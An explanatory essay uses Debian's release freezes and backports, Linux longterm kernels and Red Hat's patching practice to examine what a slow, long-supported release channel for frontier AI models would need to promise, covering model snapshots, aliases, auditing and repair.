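# Long-term-support release practices as a model for conservative frontier AI deployment

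## What release channels are, and what counts as a version of an AI model

Long-term support (LTS) is a promise by software maintainers to maintain one version for an extended period, normally by fixing its security flaws, while newer versions come out. Many operating systems, browsers and programming languages offer it. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, mostly release a new model every few months and withdraw most old ones after a year or two. One proposal is that they adopt a form of LTS by offering a slow channel alongside their newest models, meaning a model that has been tested for longer and stays the same for years except for necessary repairs.

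Whether that is a good idea depends partly on how software maintainers keep a version stable. It also depends on what "the same model" means, since a model is only one part of the system people use.

### How software projects keep a version still

Debian is a volunteer-run distribution, meaning an operating system assembled from thousands of separate programs, or packages, and tested as a whole. The project publishes it through several release channels at once. Each channel is a stream of versions with a stated balance of newness and testing. New packages go into the "unstable" channel. After some days without serious bug reports, they move into "testing", and every two years or so the project turns testing into the new "stable". Debian released the current stable version, Debian 13, on 9 August 2025.

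The slow channel depends on users of unstable to run into bugs first and report them, so that users of stable can avoid them. Browser makers rely on the same arrangement. Google's *Chrome browser release channels* advises companies to keep 5% of their users on the Beta channel, so that they can find problems before everyone else gets the update.

Debian's guidance for new users puts stability and novelty at opposite ends of a spectrum. Rolling releases are at the novelty end. Arch Linux, another distribution, has no big periodic releases; updates arrive continuously, and a significant change can come on any day. For a stable release, the project settles the contents at one date and afterwards changes almost nothing except to correct faults. Before that date, the project goes through a freeze, when it accepts fewer and fewer kinds of change. According to the Debian Handbook's *Lifecycle of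 a Release*, the freeze is meant to keep out new versions, which would bring new bugs, and let through only updates that fix something. "Stable" refers more to how little the software will change than to how good it is, since Debian drops some packages whose maintainers have not repaired them in time and ships others with faults.

Backports make this workable over several years. Suppose someone finds a security hole in a program two years after the release. The developers fix it in their newest version, which also has a redesigned menu and a different file format. Debian's security team adapts only the fix to the old version. Debian tells its users that security updates are "not a method for sneaking additional changes into the stable release".

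The Debian developer Martin Schulze explained in 2003 why this strictness matters. Hilliard, in *Re: Debian reliability growth*, called Schulze's message the best justification of the policy he had seen. Schulze wrote that people who build on a stable system do not want to check every month whether it still behaves as it should. If security updates also carried other changes, some people would stop installing them, and their machines would be more exposed than before. This is an indirect safety argument for stability, because a fix protects only those who install it.

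Long-term support (LTS) also requires people to maintain old releases. Debian's own security team covers a release for roughly three years. According to Debian, a separate group of volunteers and companies then extends support to at least five years in total. Freexian, a French company that collects contributions from organisations relying on old releases, funds part of this work. It reports about 230 funded hours a month and pays contributors 85 euros an hour, for a total of just under 20,000 euros a month. That is a small sum for patching most of an operating system. The cost is probably this low partly because each program's developers have often already written the fix, so the LTS team only has to adapt it. An AI company repairing an old model could not count on having an existing fix to adapt.

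Users of long-term-support releases give up new features, and sometimes support for new hardware, in exchange for fewer surprises. Volunteers or paid developers maintain the old version.

Debian and Google give nearly opposite advice on whether a slower release channel is safer. Debian tells anyone who cares about security to install stable, its slower channel, while Google calls Chrome's faster channel the most secure choice. Google offers companies a slower *Extended Stable channel*, which takes on new features every eight weeks, compared with every two weeks for the ordinary Stable channel. Google's engineers back-port security fixes to Extended Stable weekly, but some complex fixes reach only the ordinary channel. Mason and Ravichandran (2026) explained the reasoning in *Fresher features, faster fixes* when Chrome moved to its two-week cycle in September. Attackers can study a fix once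 it is in the public code, so users should receive it as soon as possible. AI tools that search for flaws are also increasing the number of patches to deliver.

In both Debian and Chrome, the safest release channel is the one that gets the maintainers' attention first, whether it is slow or fast. Debian's security team concentrates on stable, the slow channel, while fixes reach testing irregularly. Chrome's engineers fix the newest code first and then backport the fixes to older versions. An AI company that opened a slow channel but then put its safety staff on the next model would copy Debian's slow schedule without the maintainers' attention, which is the more useful part.

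Debian's use of "stable" as a moving name also carries over directly. The Debian developer Raphaël Hertzog explains that when a release is ready, the project points a symbolic link (a name that leads to another location) called "stable" at the new distribution. An administrator who had written "stable" in a server's configuration would therefore have moved to Debian 13 at the first full upgrade after 9 August 2025, while one who had written "bookworm", the codename of Debian 12, would have stayed on that version.

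### The parts of a deployed model

Most businesses reach a frontier model through an API, an interface through which their own program sends text to the provider's computers and receives an answer. Every request includes a model name, which is either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a fixed version with its own identifier, often a date. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. For example, OpenAI lists `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` as a snapshot and `gpt-4o` as an alias. Some aliases move often. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, `chat-latest`, which points to the newest model in the ChatGPT app, moved on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. Pinning means configuring an application to call one snapshot.

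A snapshot mainly fixes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. The deployed system that users interact with has more layers.

| Layer | What it does | Who can change it when a business uses an API |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the text so far into probabilities for the next piece of text | The provider, by issuing a new snapshot |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions ahead of each user's text | The business; the provider may add its own |
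| Safety filters | Check requests and answers, and block some | Either |
| Tools and retrieved documents | Let the model search, calculate or read company files | Either, and whoever edits the documents |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Set how much chance enters the choice of words, and how long the model reasons | The business, or the provider's defaults if the business sets nothing |
| Serving software | Runs the weights on the provider's chips | The provider |

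The lower rows matter because they cover changes that can affect a model's answers. OpenAI lets developers choose among seven levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max", and the same weights can give a different answer at each. In October 2026 OpenAI also added a faster way of serving GPT-6.1 Sol under the same model name. A speed option doesn't necessarily change any answers, but other serving changes can. For instance, rounding the weights to fewer digits makes a model cheaper to run and sometimes changes which word it picks when two are almost equally likely.

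An imaginary insurer uses a model to decide whether to pay each incoming claim, ask for documents, or send it to an investigator. It has pinned a snapshot, so the weights stay the same all year, but the sorting still changes. In March the claims department adds a line to the system prompt about being careful with missing receipts, and a claim for a burst pipe with no plumber's invoice now goes to an investigator instead of getting a request for documents. In May the company uploads a new claims manual, which the model reads before it answers, and the limit for automatic payment drops. In July the provider tightens a filter against violent content. Claims that describe an assault now get blank answers, which the insurer's code sends to an investigator. The insurer also never set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, so its borderline cases could change if the provider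 changes the default.

Now suppose the insurer had used an alias. When the provider points it to a new snapshot, a different model starts sorting the claims, even though nobody at the insurer has changed any code. If the new model treats two claims in a hundred differently and the insurer receives a thousand a day, twenty customers a day get a different result. No error message appears, because nothing in the software has failed.

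The example is invented, but the conditions for the part about aliases are common. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic checker over 692 open-source projects that call language models. It found at least one call without a pinned version in 381 projects (55%), and at least one that left the temperature unset in 304 (44%). The checker reads one file at a time, so it can miss a version that the developers set in another file. Still, on a hand-labelled sample, about 87% of its warnings about pinning were correct, and it caught about 86% of the real cases. The study covers only open-source Python code, and insurers and banks may well be more careful.

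Providers acknowledge that snapshots differ. In a 2023 blog post, which a developer quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, OpenAI explained that it lets customers pin a version because a new one may do worse on some tasks even though it improves on most measures. Surprisingly, OpenAI's API reference, of which Apidog hosts a copy, classes changed behaviour between snapshots as "backwards-compatible", the term engineers use for updates that should not break anything built on the old version. The form of the request and the reply stays the same, but the content of the reply can differ, and a product such as a claims classifier depends on that content. OpenAI advises developers to pin a version and to write evals, which are tests they run on the model's answers.

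An auditor therefore cannot tell from a model's name what produced a given answer. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, say that a company in a regulated industry should be able to retrieve, for any output, the model version and its configuration, the exact prompt, the documents that the system supplied, and the latest test results for that prompt. The list is sensible and demanding, but it omits the provider's filters and serving software, which a customer usually cannot record.

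Badagi and colleagues also identify the main difference between the two kinds of pinning. A pinned software library will work the same way years from now, while providers retire hosted models, by their estimate, within twelve to eighteen months of general availability. The Debian administrator keeps a copy of the pinned version on their own disk, whereas the insurer can use its pinned model only for as long as the provider chooses to serve it. A company that downloads a model with published weights is closer to the administrator's position. It controls nearly every layer in the table, but it is also responsible for repairing those layers.

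### Four promises in one word

A provider that calls a model stable may be promising any of four things: that the model will stay available until some date, that its behaviour will not change, that someone will fix its faults, or that any change will be announced beforehand. Debian offers its stable users something close to all four, which may be why the word rarely needs explaining there.

With AI models, a provider can keep one of these promises without keeping the others. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI gave developers six months' notice that it would remove several image models on 1 December, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. An alias can stay available for years while the behaviour behind it changes several times. A pinned snapshot keeps its behaviour, including its faults, at least as far as the weights determine it. If someone discovers a phrase that reliably makes the model ignore its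 instructions, the phrase will keep working until the provider adds a filter or the customer moves to another model.

Repairing software conflicts with keeping its behaviour unchanged, because every repair changes something. Debian mostly avoids this conflict by keeping backports small enough for a reviewer to read the altered lines. Reviewers can't read changes to a model's weights this way, and training a model to remove one fault can change its answers to other questions. How narrowly developers can repair a model is an empirical question. If narrow repair proves impractical, an LTS model would have to keep its known faults or stop being the same model.

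Safety, auditing and building on models require different promises from a slow, pinned channel, so the channel could easily help an insurer that builds on a model without helping safety. The insurer needs availability and notice, and cares about behaviour only where it affects claims. An auditor mostly needs behaviour to stay the same across all the layers, so that the system tested is also the system in use. Safety depends heavily on repair, and possibly on longer testing before release. An old model could be more dangerous than its successor if the successor resists misuse better, or less dangerous if the successor has abilities that nobody yet understands.

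## Debian: how a package passes from unstable to stable

Debian can promise users of its stable release few changes because every change must first pass a series of checks, which become stricter as a release approaches. Most of the early checks are automated. By the last two weeks before a release, the release team, the Debian developers who coordinate it, must approve each change manually.

### From experimental to testing

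For most packages, upstream developers write the program, and a Debian maintainer turns it into a package and looks after it. The maintainer normally uploads a new version to unstable. If the new version is likely to break other packages, the maintainer can first put it in experimental, a staging area where people can try it without affecting unstable.

Migration software then controls when a package may move from unstable to testing. Under Debian 13's freeze policy, the normal wait is 2 days for high-priority uploads, 5 for medium and 10 for low. Passing automated tests written by maintainers, called autopkgtests, shortens the wait. Debian also uses these tests to check whether one package has broken another. If a new version of an image library makes a photo program's test fail, the library stays in unstable. Paul Gevers of the release team reminded colleagues that the person who uploaded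 the library is responsible for filing bug reports against the packages that need updating (Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*).

The software also holds back any package that has a new release-critical bug, one serious enough to make it unfit for release, or that no longer installs or uninstalls cleanly. It accepts only programs compiled on Debian's own build machines. Nobody on the release team reads the change at this stage.

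In May 2026 the team added a requirement that new packages be reproducible, which means that anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program. Outsiders can then confirm that the program people install comes from the source code that others have inspected. Gevers wrote in a follow-up message that maintainers can ask for exceptions.

The wait works because people are using unstable during it. An AI company that held back a finished model without letting anyone use it would miss much of that testing.

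If a release-critical bug isn't fixed, Debian's software warns the maintainer and then removes the package from testing, along with any others that depend on it. "Key packages" are exempt because Debian considers them too important to drop automatically. Removal helps keep a release on schedule, because Debian can ship without a photo program, for example. A company whose new model fails a safety test can't remove the faulty part of the weights, although it could withhold a tool or a feature.

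### The Debian 13 freeze

The freeze for Debian 13 (trixie) had four phases. It began on 15 March 2025 with the transition and toolchain freeze. A transition is a change in one package that forces changes in others, most often a new version of a shared library. Transitions can take a long time, and an unfinished one can block unrelated fixes in every package involved. The toolchain is the set of compilers and similar packages used to build all the others, so a fault in it may mean finding and rebuilding many programs. Maintainers were therefore not allowed to start new transitions or change the toolchain without the release team's prior agreement. They also had to keep other large or disruptive changes out of unstable, and Gevers (2025), in *Debian trixie Transition and Toolchain freeze*, directed those to experimental. The waiting times stayed at 2, 5 and 10 days. No software enforced the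 new bans, so the team relied on maintainers to respect them.

After the soft freeze began on 15 April, a package that was not already in testing could not join Debian 13, and one that was removed from testing could not return. Every upload had to wait at least 10 days before moving to testing, even if its tests passed, so that users had longer to notice regressions. Maintainers were supposed to upload only small, targeted fixes. They mostly judged for themselves what counted as small, but the release team could block an upload it considered disruptive.

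Debian had planned the hard freeze for 15 May but began it two days late, as Gevers (2025) announced in *Bits from the Debian Release Team*. From 17 May, any change to a key package, or to a package without substantial automated tests, needed an "unblock", the release team's explicit permission to enter testing. Other packages could still enter without review after 20 days. Maintainers who had written good tests for these packages therefore kept some independence for another ten weeks, which is an incentive to write tests.

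The full freeze of 27 July extended manual review to every package. The team planned to accept only critical fixes in the final week, according to a message that Linux Compatible republished. Debian 13 came out on 9 August, 21 weeks after the first stage of the freeze began.

Ramacher (2024), writing for the release team in *Updates to the trixie freeze policy*, reported that maintainers had lost motivation as the Debian 12 freeze went on. The people who prepare the installer, however, need packages that don't change while they work. The team hoped to satisfy both groups by freezing the packages that matter to the installer early and the rest later. Its first proposal put two months between the toolchain freeze and the ban on new transitions, but the final schedule started both on the same day. When the team set the dates, it apologised for the short notice in another message that Linux Compatible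 carried.

Debian 14, codenamed forky, had no official release date in October 2026. Linuxiac's *Debian Opens Artwork Call for Debian 14 “Forky”* (2026) gives an expected release in mid-2027. Debian's *Lifecycle Overview* puts the start of a freeze about 18 months into the cycle, which would be around February 2027. One person on a Debian mailing list guessed 15 March 2027, but the release team has not adopted that date.

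### One fix and one new version, phase by phase

Suppose version 4.1 of a photo organiser is in Debian testing. It crashes when it opens a photo that has no date, and changing six lines of code fixes the crash. The upstream developers have also published version 4.2, which includes the same fix but adds face recognition and a new file format for the photo catalogue. The program has good automated tests and is not a key package, and the maintainer uploads everything at medium priority. The crash is listed in Debian's bug tracker as "important", one step below release-critical.

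| Date of upload | Six-line fix to 4.1 | New version 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the freeze | Enters testing after 5 days at most | Enters on the same terms |
| 20 March (transition and toolchain freeze) | Enters after 5 days at most | The software would admit it on the same terms, but the maintainer should put it in experimental if it is disruptive |
| 20 April (soft freeze) | Enters after 10 days | Breaks the policy; enters after 10 days unless the release team blocks it |
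| 20 May (hard freeze) | Enters after 20 days | Breaks the policy; may enter after 20 days, but if it causes regressions the team can remove the whole program without warning |
| 28 July (full freeze) | Enters only if the release team approves | The release team refuses it |
| 5 August (last week) | Waits for an update after the release | The release team refuses it |

During the Debian 13 freeze, fixes took longer to deliver but remained acceptable until the final days. New versions were discouraged months before the software blocked them, so a careless maintainer could still have got one into testing until late July. Doing so risked the package's place in the release, because any package removed from testing after the soft freeze was excluded from Debian 13.

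If the program had no automated tests, even the six-line fix would have needed the release team's approval from 17 May onwards. Even with the tests, a fix uploaded after 7 July would have needed approval, because its 20-day wait would not have ended before the full freeze began.

### What the release team reads

Debian's policy defines a targeted fix as "one with only the minimum necessary changes to resolve a bug". During the hard and full freezes, the team accepts such fixes for release-critical bugs. It also accepts fixes for important bugs, translations and corrections to documentation, provided they can go through unstable in the usual way. The policy lists changes that maintainers should avoid, such as tidying up code, moving files between packages and adding support for another version of a programming language. Many of these would be harmless or even welcome at another time, but each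 gives the reviewer more to read and could break something, without fixing the bug.

To get an unblock, the maintainer sends the release team a line-by-line comparison of the source code. The request must also describe the fault, justify the change and explain how the maintainer tested the fix. A new upstream version can pass only if its changes are limited to those a targeted fix would make.

The comparison has to be between the version now in testing and the proposed one, even if unstable has had other versions in between. Suppose the photo program's maintainer uploaded 4.2 to unstable in June and the release team blocked it. In July the maintainer adds a two-line repair to 4.2 and asks for an unblock. Testing still has 4.1, so the upload would bring face recognition and the new catalogue format into Debian 13 along with the repair. The release team therefore has to review all of these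 changes, and would refuse the request.

The maintainer can solve this by reverting the package in unstable to 4.1 and applying only the fix. Because a package manager treats only a higher version number as an update, the policy suggests a version number such as "4.2+really4.1". Under the policy, an ugly version number is no reason to bypass unstable. Maintainers can bypass it when a fix can't go through unstable, for example because the version there depends on another package that the release team won't admit. The team strongly prefers that fixes go through unstable, which is also why it asks maintainers not to upload anything there during the freeze that they don't intend for the release. In practice, the freeze therefore slows unstable down too.

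An AI company can't read the difference between two sets of weights, but it could still apply this rule when updating a slow-channel model. It would compare the candidate's answers with those of the model its customers are using, not just those of the latest internal version. Several rounds of training might each look like a minor change from the last and still add up to a model that treats customers' requests quite differently.

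### After the release

Once a version becomes stable, fixes can reach users by two main routes. If a flaw is serious, the security team issues an advisory and publishes the fix immediately. Fixes for less severe flaws wait for a point release, a batch of corrections that raises the version number, for example from 13.6 to 13.7. That wait can last up to two months, according to a talk by the Debian developer Samuel Henrique reported in *Understanding Debian's security processes* (Brockmeier, 2025). A point release also includes fixes that Debian has already published, so users who regularly install security updates already have most of its contents.

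The stable release managers decide what goes into a point release. *Bits from the SRMs* (Wiltshire, 2026) asks maintainers for much the same evidence as an unblock request: a comparison of the source code, the reasons for the change and the bug numbers. The managers have scheduled a point release for Debian 13 every two months until May 2027. Debian 13.7, due on 12 September 2026, collected the fixes from 92 security advisories and corrected 106 packages (Markovic, 2026, *Debian 13.7 ships the fixes behind 92 security advisories, updates 106 packages*).

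Even a small backport can introduce a regression. In the 13.5 update of May 2026, Debian had to repair a memory leak in an earlier security fix for Dovecot, a mail server. A stable release also needs a few updates to stay correct as the world around it changes. The 13.5 update included new time-zone data for British Columbia, and the last update to Debian 12, published in July 2026, had to deal with the expiry of a certificate that most PCs use to check their start-up software. For licensing reasons, the Debian 12 update also reverted a database that applications use to look up internet addresses to a version from about December 2019.

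Debian's preference for minimal fixes also has exceptions. That final Debian 12 update included whole new upstream versions of MariaDB, a database program, and 7zip, which compresses files. Freexian had reported in January that 7zip's developers do not reveal which changes fix which security holes, which makes it difficult to backport a single fix. Taking the whole new version is then probably the better of two poor options. An AI company would face the same choice with every fix if it couldn't separate that fix from everything else a training run changes.

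Debian sometimes removes a package from a stable release. The 13.5 update removed an add-on for the mail program Thunderbird because Thunderbird 140 had superseded it.

### Old releases and the people paid to maintain them

Debian 12, codenamed bookworm, passed to the LTS team in stages during 2026. The team took over security fixes on 11 June, according to Freexian (2026). The release managers issued their final point release on 11 July. Debian formally ended regular support a day later in *Security support for Bookworm handed over to the LTS team* (2026), promising fixes until 30 June 2028 and encouraging users to move to Debian 13 where they can.

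LTS covers less than the support that precedes it. It supports five processor families. According to the Debian Wiki's *Bookworm*, it excludes all games and a list of other packages. One of these is LXD, which runs virtual machines and containers; Beucler (2026), in *bookworm EOL*, marked it as end-of-life in Debian 12 two days after the handover. Users can install a small program that checks their machine for unsupported packages. An AI company could similarly maintain a model for text while dropping, say, its image tools, provided it told customers which parts it had stopped repairing.

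Freexian's sponsors include Toshiba, Roche, the University of Oxford and CERN, and several have paid for more than ten years. In January 2026 their money supported 20 contributors, who released 33 advisories covering fixes for 216 known security flaws (CVEs).

*Monthly report about Debian Long Term Support, September 2026* (Ruano Rincón, 2026) reports that 20 contributors released 41 advisories fixing 1,854 CVEs that month, amid this year's surge in flaws found by AI. That is more than eight times as many CVEs with the same number of paid contributors. The work can't have grown as fast as the count, because one update can fix hundreds of CVEs. A single Linux kernel update fixed 414 of September's total. *Monthly report about Debian Long Term Support, August 2026* (Alteholz, 2026) reports that one update to the Chromium browser fixed 375 of that month's 1,885. The number of advisories, which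 rose by about a quarter between January and September, is probably a better measure of the effort, though it doesn't count the work of sorting through reports that turn out not to matter.

The LTS team's work gets harder when upstream developers stop supporting the version that Debian uses. The developers of OpenSSL, a library that many programs use to encrypt their connections, ended support for the 3.0 series on 7 September 2026. Debian 12 uses that series and has almost 22 months of support left, so the LTS team will have to adapt fixes from newer versions, whose code may differ more and more from 3.0. The team also depends on package maintainers' cooperation. In June, one contributor prepared targeted fixes for a package, but the maintainer ignored them and uploaded a new upstream version instead.

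Debian 11's five years of support ended on 31 August 2026, when Debian announced that it would publish no further security updates and that outside parties would maintain a subset of the packages. Freexian provides this further support, called Extended LTS, which can add up to five more years. Customers pay for the service, but the updates are free to everyone. Those customers decide which packages and processors are covered, so non-paying users benefit only if their needs match a customer's.

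### Old software and missing fixes

The most familiar complaint about Debian stable is that its software is old. In a December 2025 mailing-list discussion of plans for Debian 14, the developer Francesco Lovergine warned that, with two to three years between releases, the software in Debian 14 risks becoming obsolete during the release's own life. A colleague replied that two extra repositories, backports and fasttrack, exist for such cases. The backports repository, confusingly, contains whole new versions from testing, rebuilt to run on stable. Backports help someone who needs one recent program on an otherwise unchanging machine, but they do little for someone who needs a long-lived version of that program. Debian stopped supporting the backports repository for Debian 12 when that release's regular support ended.

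Users also ask why Debian backports fixes when upstream has already published a repaired version. Henrique answers that the new version might break the way users work. Backporting is laborious, though, and someone has to repeat it for each release Debian still supports.

One side effect is false alarms from some security scanners, which check only a program's version number and, because it is old, report flaws that Debian has already fixed. Henrique said that a good scanner uses Debian's published data, and that customers should tell the makers of other scanners that their product is broken. He also faulted Debian, estimating that roughly 20% of the flaws reported in its container images (ready-made copies of the system that developers build on) are false positives. In these cases, the faulty code is in the source package but not in the program people run, a distinction that Debian's tracking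 tools could not yet make in July 2025. Developers at Freexian had written a fix for this, which was awaiting the security team's review.

Other flaws are real and stay open. Debian probably misses some because there are so many to sort through. The public catalogue gained 40,274 CVEs in 2024, and Debian fixed 2,046 in its stable release. It leaves others open deliberately, because it judges the repair too risky or too complicated, or the flaw too minor or practically impossible to exploit. Henrique gave the example of a program that supports several network protocols. Upstream finds a hole in one of them and closes it by deleting support for that protocol. People choose stable so that their systems will keep working, so Debian's developers weigh the damage from the hole against the damage from removing the feature. If the hole is bad enough, they remove the feature. Otherwise the hole stays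 open until the next release, and anyone who wants it closed sooner has to upgrade or stop using that protocol.

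## The Linux kernel: old versions that receive only fixes

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and shares it among programs. Debian, Android phones and most web servers use the Linux kernel. Linus Torvalds, who started the project in 1991, still decides what enters the main development line, called mainline, and publishes a new version every nine or ten weeks. Anyone who wants to stay on one version for years can use a "longterm" kernel, the project's name for an LTS release. Greg Kroah-Hartman and Sasha Levin maintain these.

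Debian 13, for example, uses the longterm series 6.12. The series keeps that number for its whole life, and each batch of fixes raises only a third number after it, such as from 6.12.84 to 6.12.85. Batches come about once a week. On one Friday in early 2026, Kroah-Hartman updated six series at once (LWN's *Six stable kernels for Friday* (2026)). The oldest of the six dates from 2020.

### How a fix reaches an old kernel

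*Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, allows a fix into an old kernel only if the same fix, or an equivalent, is already in mainline. Otherwise users could lose the fix when they upgrade. A fix for one old series must also go into every newer series that is still supported, so that someone who moves from 5.10 to 5.15 doesn't get the fault back.

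A change to an old version must be obviously correct and tested, and no longer than 100 lines, including the unchanged lines around it. It must fix a problem that bothers people, such as a crash, lost data or a security hole. Spelling corrections don't qualify, and a theoretical fault qualifies only if someone explains how an attacker could exploit it. The main exception is a device ID, a line that lets an existing driver recognise another piece of hardware.

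The developer who writes a fix usually selects it for the old kernels by adding a line addressed to the stable team when submitting it to mainline. Otherwise, someone else can request it by email, or a tool such as AUTOSEL, which looks for unmarked fixes, may find it. The kernel developer Ted Ts'o pointed out in LWN's *Quote of the week* (2026) that neural networks have helped choose fixes for LTS kernels since 2018. Developers can exempt a change from these tools but must give a reason.

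If the old code differs from mainline, somebody has to adapt the fix, identify the original and justify every difference. Reviewers then have 48 hours to object. The maintainers publish the remaining fixes as a release candidate, which volunteers and companies test on their own machines. The maintainers then release the new version. Fixes from the kernel's security team skip the normal review. This process is much faster than Debian's, where changes can wait up to 20 days during a freeze, but it relies heavily on any problems having already surfaced in mainline.

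Old versions also receive some changes that are not fixes. OpenNET's *Changelog in Linux kernel 6.18.66* lists a new option for a network file system and a conversion of the same code to a newer internal interface. Later fixes may depend on changes like these, and including the changes is then easier than rewriting each fix to work without them.

### Copy Fail, from mainline to the old series

In 2017, a kernel change made the code that encrypts data for ordinary programs write its result over the input in memory instead of to a separate place. Years later, researchers discovered that someone who could already run programs on a machine could use this to take the machine over, a flaw they called Copy Fail.

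The fix mostly restores the code from before 2017. Its description, reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), describes it as a cleanup: "Get rid of all the complexity added for in-place operation". A busy maintainer would not learn from this description that the change closes a serious vulnerability.

| Date in 2026 | Where the fix was |
|---|---|
| 5 April | In mainline, in a test release of version 7.0 |
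| 11 April | In 6.18.22, the newest longterm series, and in 6.19.12 |
| 22 April | The flaw gets its public CVE entry |
| 30 April | In 6.12.85, 6.6.137, 6.1.170 and 5.15.204; by then a working exploit is public |
| 4 May | In Red Hat's updates for its enterprise customers |

For 19 days, attackers could read a fix that was in the newest longterm kernel but not in the older ones. When a user, Paul Menzel, asked what had happened, Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied in *copy.fail and backport to LTS 6.12 and earlier* that nobody had done the backport, probably because nobody had noticed or cared at the time. He added that the older LTS kernels had "thousands of unfixed CVEs". The maintainers had tried and failed to apply the fixes for these, so distributions and users who relied on the old series would have to send in working versions.

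The Copy Fail backport shows why a first attempt can fail. The mainline fix mostly removes code, but AlmaLinux, a free distribution compatible with Red Hat's, had to adapt it to a kernel based on version 5.14. The adapted fix, in AlmaLinux's *CVE-2026-31431 ("Copy Fail")*, combines ten changes in a 962-line file. openEuler, another distribution, needed a similar collection. One of the changes adds a function for copying data between scattered pieces of memory, which the repaired code uses and the old kernel lacked.

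All of these series were officially in support throughout April. Users could tell from the support date that somebody would accept and publish fixes for a series, but not how many known faults were still open. A customer choosing a long-lived AI model would need to ask about both.

### Red Hat keeps the number and patches the code itself

Red Hat sells Red Hat Enterprise Linux to companies that want to run one version for about a decade. Users of a longterm kernel take all the fixes in each weekly batch, while Red Hat picks individual fixes and applies them to its own older versions. Its customers pay for that work.

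Red Hat's *Backporting Security Fixes* describes the work in three steps. Engineers separate the fix from other changes, make sure it has no unwanted side effects, and apply it to the version customers already have. In the page's example, the developers of PHP, a language for building websites, ended support for version 5.3 on 14 August 2014. A flaw discovered two months later could let an attacker crash a PHP program or perhaps run their own code. PHP's developers fixed it in 5.4, but moving a website from 5.3 to 5.4 could break the site. Red Hat added the 5.4 fix to 5.3, so its customers could remove the flaw without rewriting anything.

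Red Hat sometimes makes an exception for a program that other programs don't depend on, such as a web browser, and ships a whole new version after testing it.

Because the main version number stays the same, it no longer shows whether a program is safe. In Red Hat's example, a package stayed at 4.2.46 but received a security fix in 4.2.46-28 and another repair in 4.2.46-31. As with Debian, some scanners ignore the suffix and raise false alarms. Since January 2000, Red Hat has put CVE names in its security notices so customers can look up a flaw and see when the company fixed it. It also publishes the notices in a form that scanners can read.

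Red Hat's enterprise customers pay for backports, but they got the fix for Copy Fail later than users of Fedora, a free distribution that Red Hat sponsors and that follows new kernels closely. Early on 30 April, a Fedora developer wrote in Red Hat's bug report, *CVE-2026-31431 kernel* (2026), that every current Fedora release already had the fix. The enterprise customers got it on 4 May, after SUSE and AlmaLinux had published updates and someone had asked in the same report when to expect one. This is only one flaw, and users of a slow channel would be safer if a new kernel introduced a vulnerability that the old one never had.

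### The flood of 2026

Willy Tarreau, a veteran kernel developer quoted in Willison (2026), said the kernel's private security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. In 2025 it received about ten a week, an increase he attributed entirely to worthless AI-generated reports. Since January 2026 it had received five to ten a day, roughly twenty times the rate of two years before. Most of the new reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Independent reports of the same bug, which had never occurred before, began arriving daily.

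By May, Torvalds was calling the list "almost entirely unmanageable". That month, Tarreau (2026) proposed new guidance in *Documentation* on what counts as a security bug, because most of the reports from automated tools belonged in the ordinary bug process.

Then, in July, the kernel team published 432 CVEs in just over 31 hours. In *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, a message to a security mailing list, Schaumann (2026) wrote that nobody could sensibly rank so many changes one by one. The burst looked worse than it was, because the entries had been waiting in public for weeks. Kroah-Hartman replied that he had spent a weekend catching up on a review queue after six weeks of conferences and holidays.

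Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* describes slides by Kroah-Hartman showing that developers fixed about 500 CVEs per kernel release through much of the 6.x series, more than 1,000 in 7.0 and more than 1,500 in 7.2. Reviewing these fixes takes time away from other work. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, wrote "We are completely overwhelmed" and estimated that AI had driven between a third and a half of 648 patches in one cycle, and that these were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications.

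In November Torvalds thought the situation might be starting to improve. The lead developer of BPF, one part of the kernel, had told him that fixes there were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds added that most other areas probably hadn't reached that point (Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026)). Improvement in one part of the kernel is weak evidence of a wider trend. The same week Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at the chip designer Arm, said he would stop offering reviews outside the areas he maintains. AI-generated patches had grown to half of what he saw in review.

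Backporting requires the same people who sort reports about the newest code. If they are busy with those reports, fixes take longer to reach the older kernels, and every new fix adds to the backporting work.

### What a CVE count measures

A CVE entry means that a flaw could affect security somewhere. The kernel team gives one to almost any bug fix that might matter, because it can't know how people use the kernel. A bug that is harmless on a laptop could be serious on a shared server. In *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Wheeler (2026), a Linux Foundation employee speaking for himself, explained that when the team can't be certain whether a bug is a vulnerability, it assumes that it is. When another participant suggested that only one of the 432 entries might be a real security problem and the rest corrected typos, Wheeler answered that typos in comments don't get CVEs.

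Any one machine also never uses most of the kernel's code, such as drivers for other hardware. Kroah-Hartman advises administrators to compare the files that a CVE affects with the files in their own kernel. That normally leaves about 10% of the entries, so July's 432 would fall to around 43 for an ordinary system. The comparison still takes work, though software can do most of it. In *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Meissner (2026), of the distribution SUSE, said his company had greatly increased its automation to deal with around 4,500 kernel CVEs in 2024 and 2025.

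A long list of CVEs therefore exaggerates the danger to a typical machine, but it is hard to tell beforehand which entries are safe to ignore. Copy Fail's CVE entry had a dull description, and Wheeler noted that AI tools are getting better at turning minor bugs into working attacks. Kroah-Hartman has said most of the 13 CVEs his team resolves on an average day are more severe than the few that get names and logos.

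### Should old versions stay still?

Schaumann, who works on security at Akamai, a large internet company, set out three ways to respond. An organisation can install every update on all its machines at regular intervals, study each CVE and backport the fixes that matter, or wait until a CVE makes the news and then patch in a panic. Schaumann thought regular updates were best but had never seen them work in a large environment. Studying each CVE had stopped being practical some time ago, and most organisations waited for the news. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) mentions long quality checks and contractual obligations among the obstacles to constant updating.

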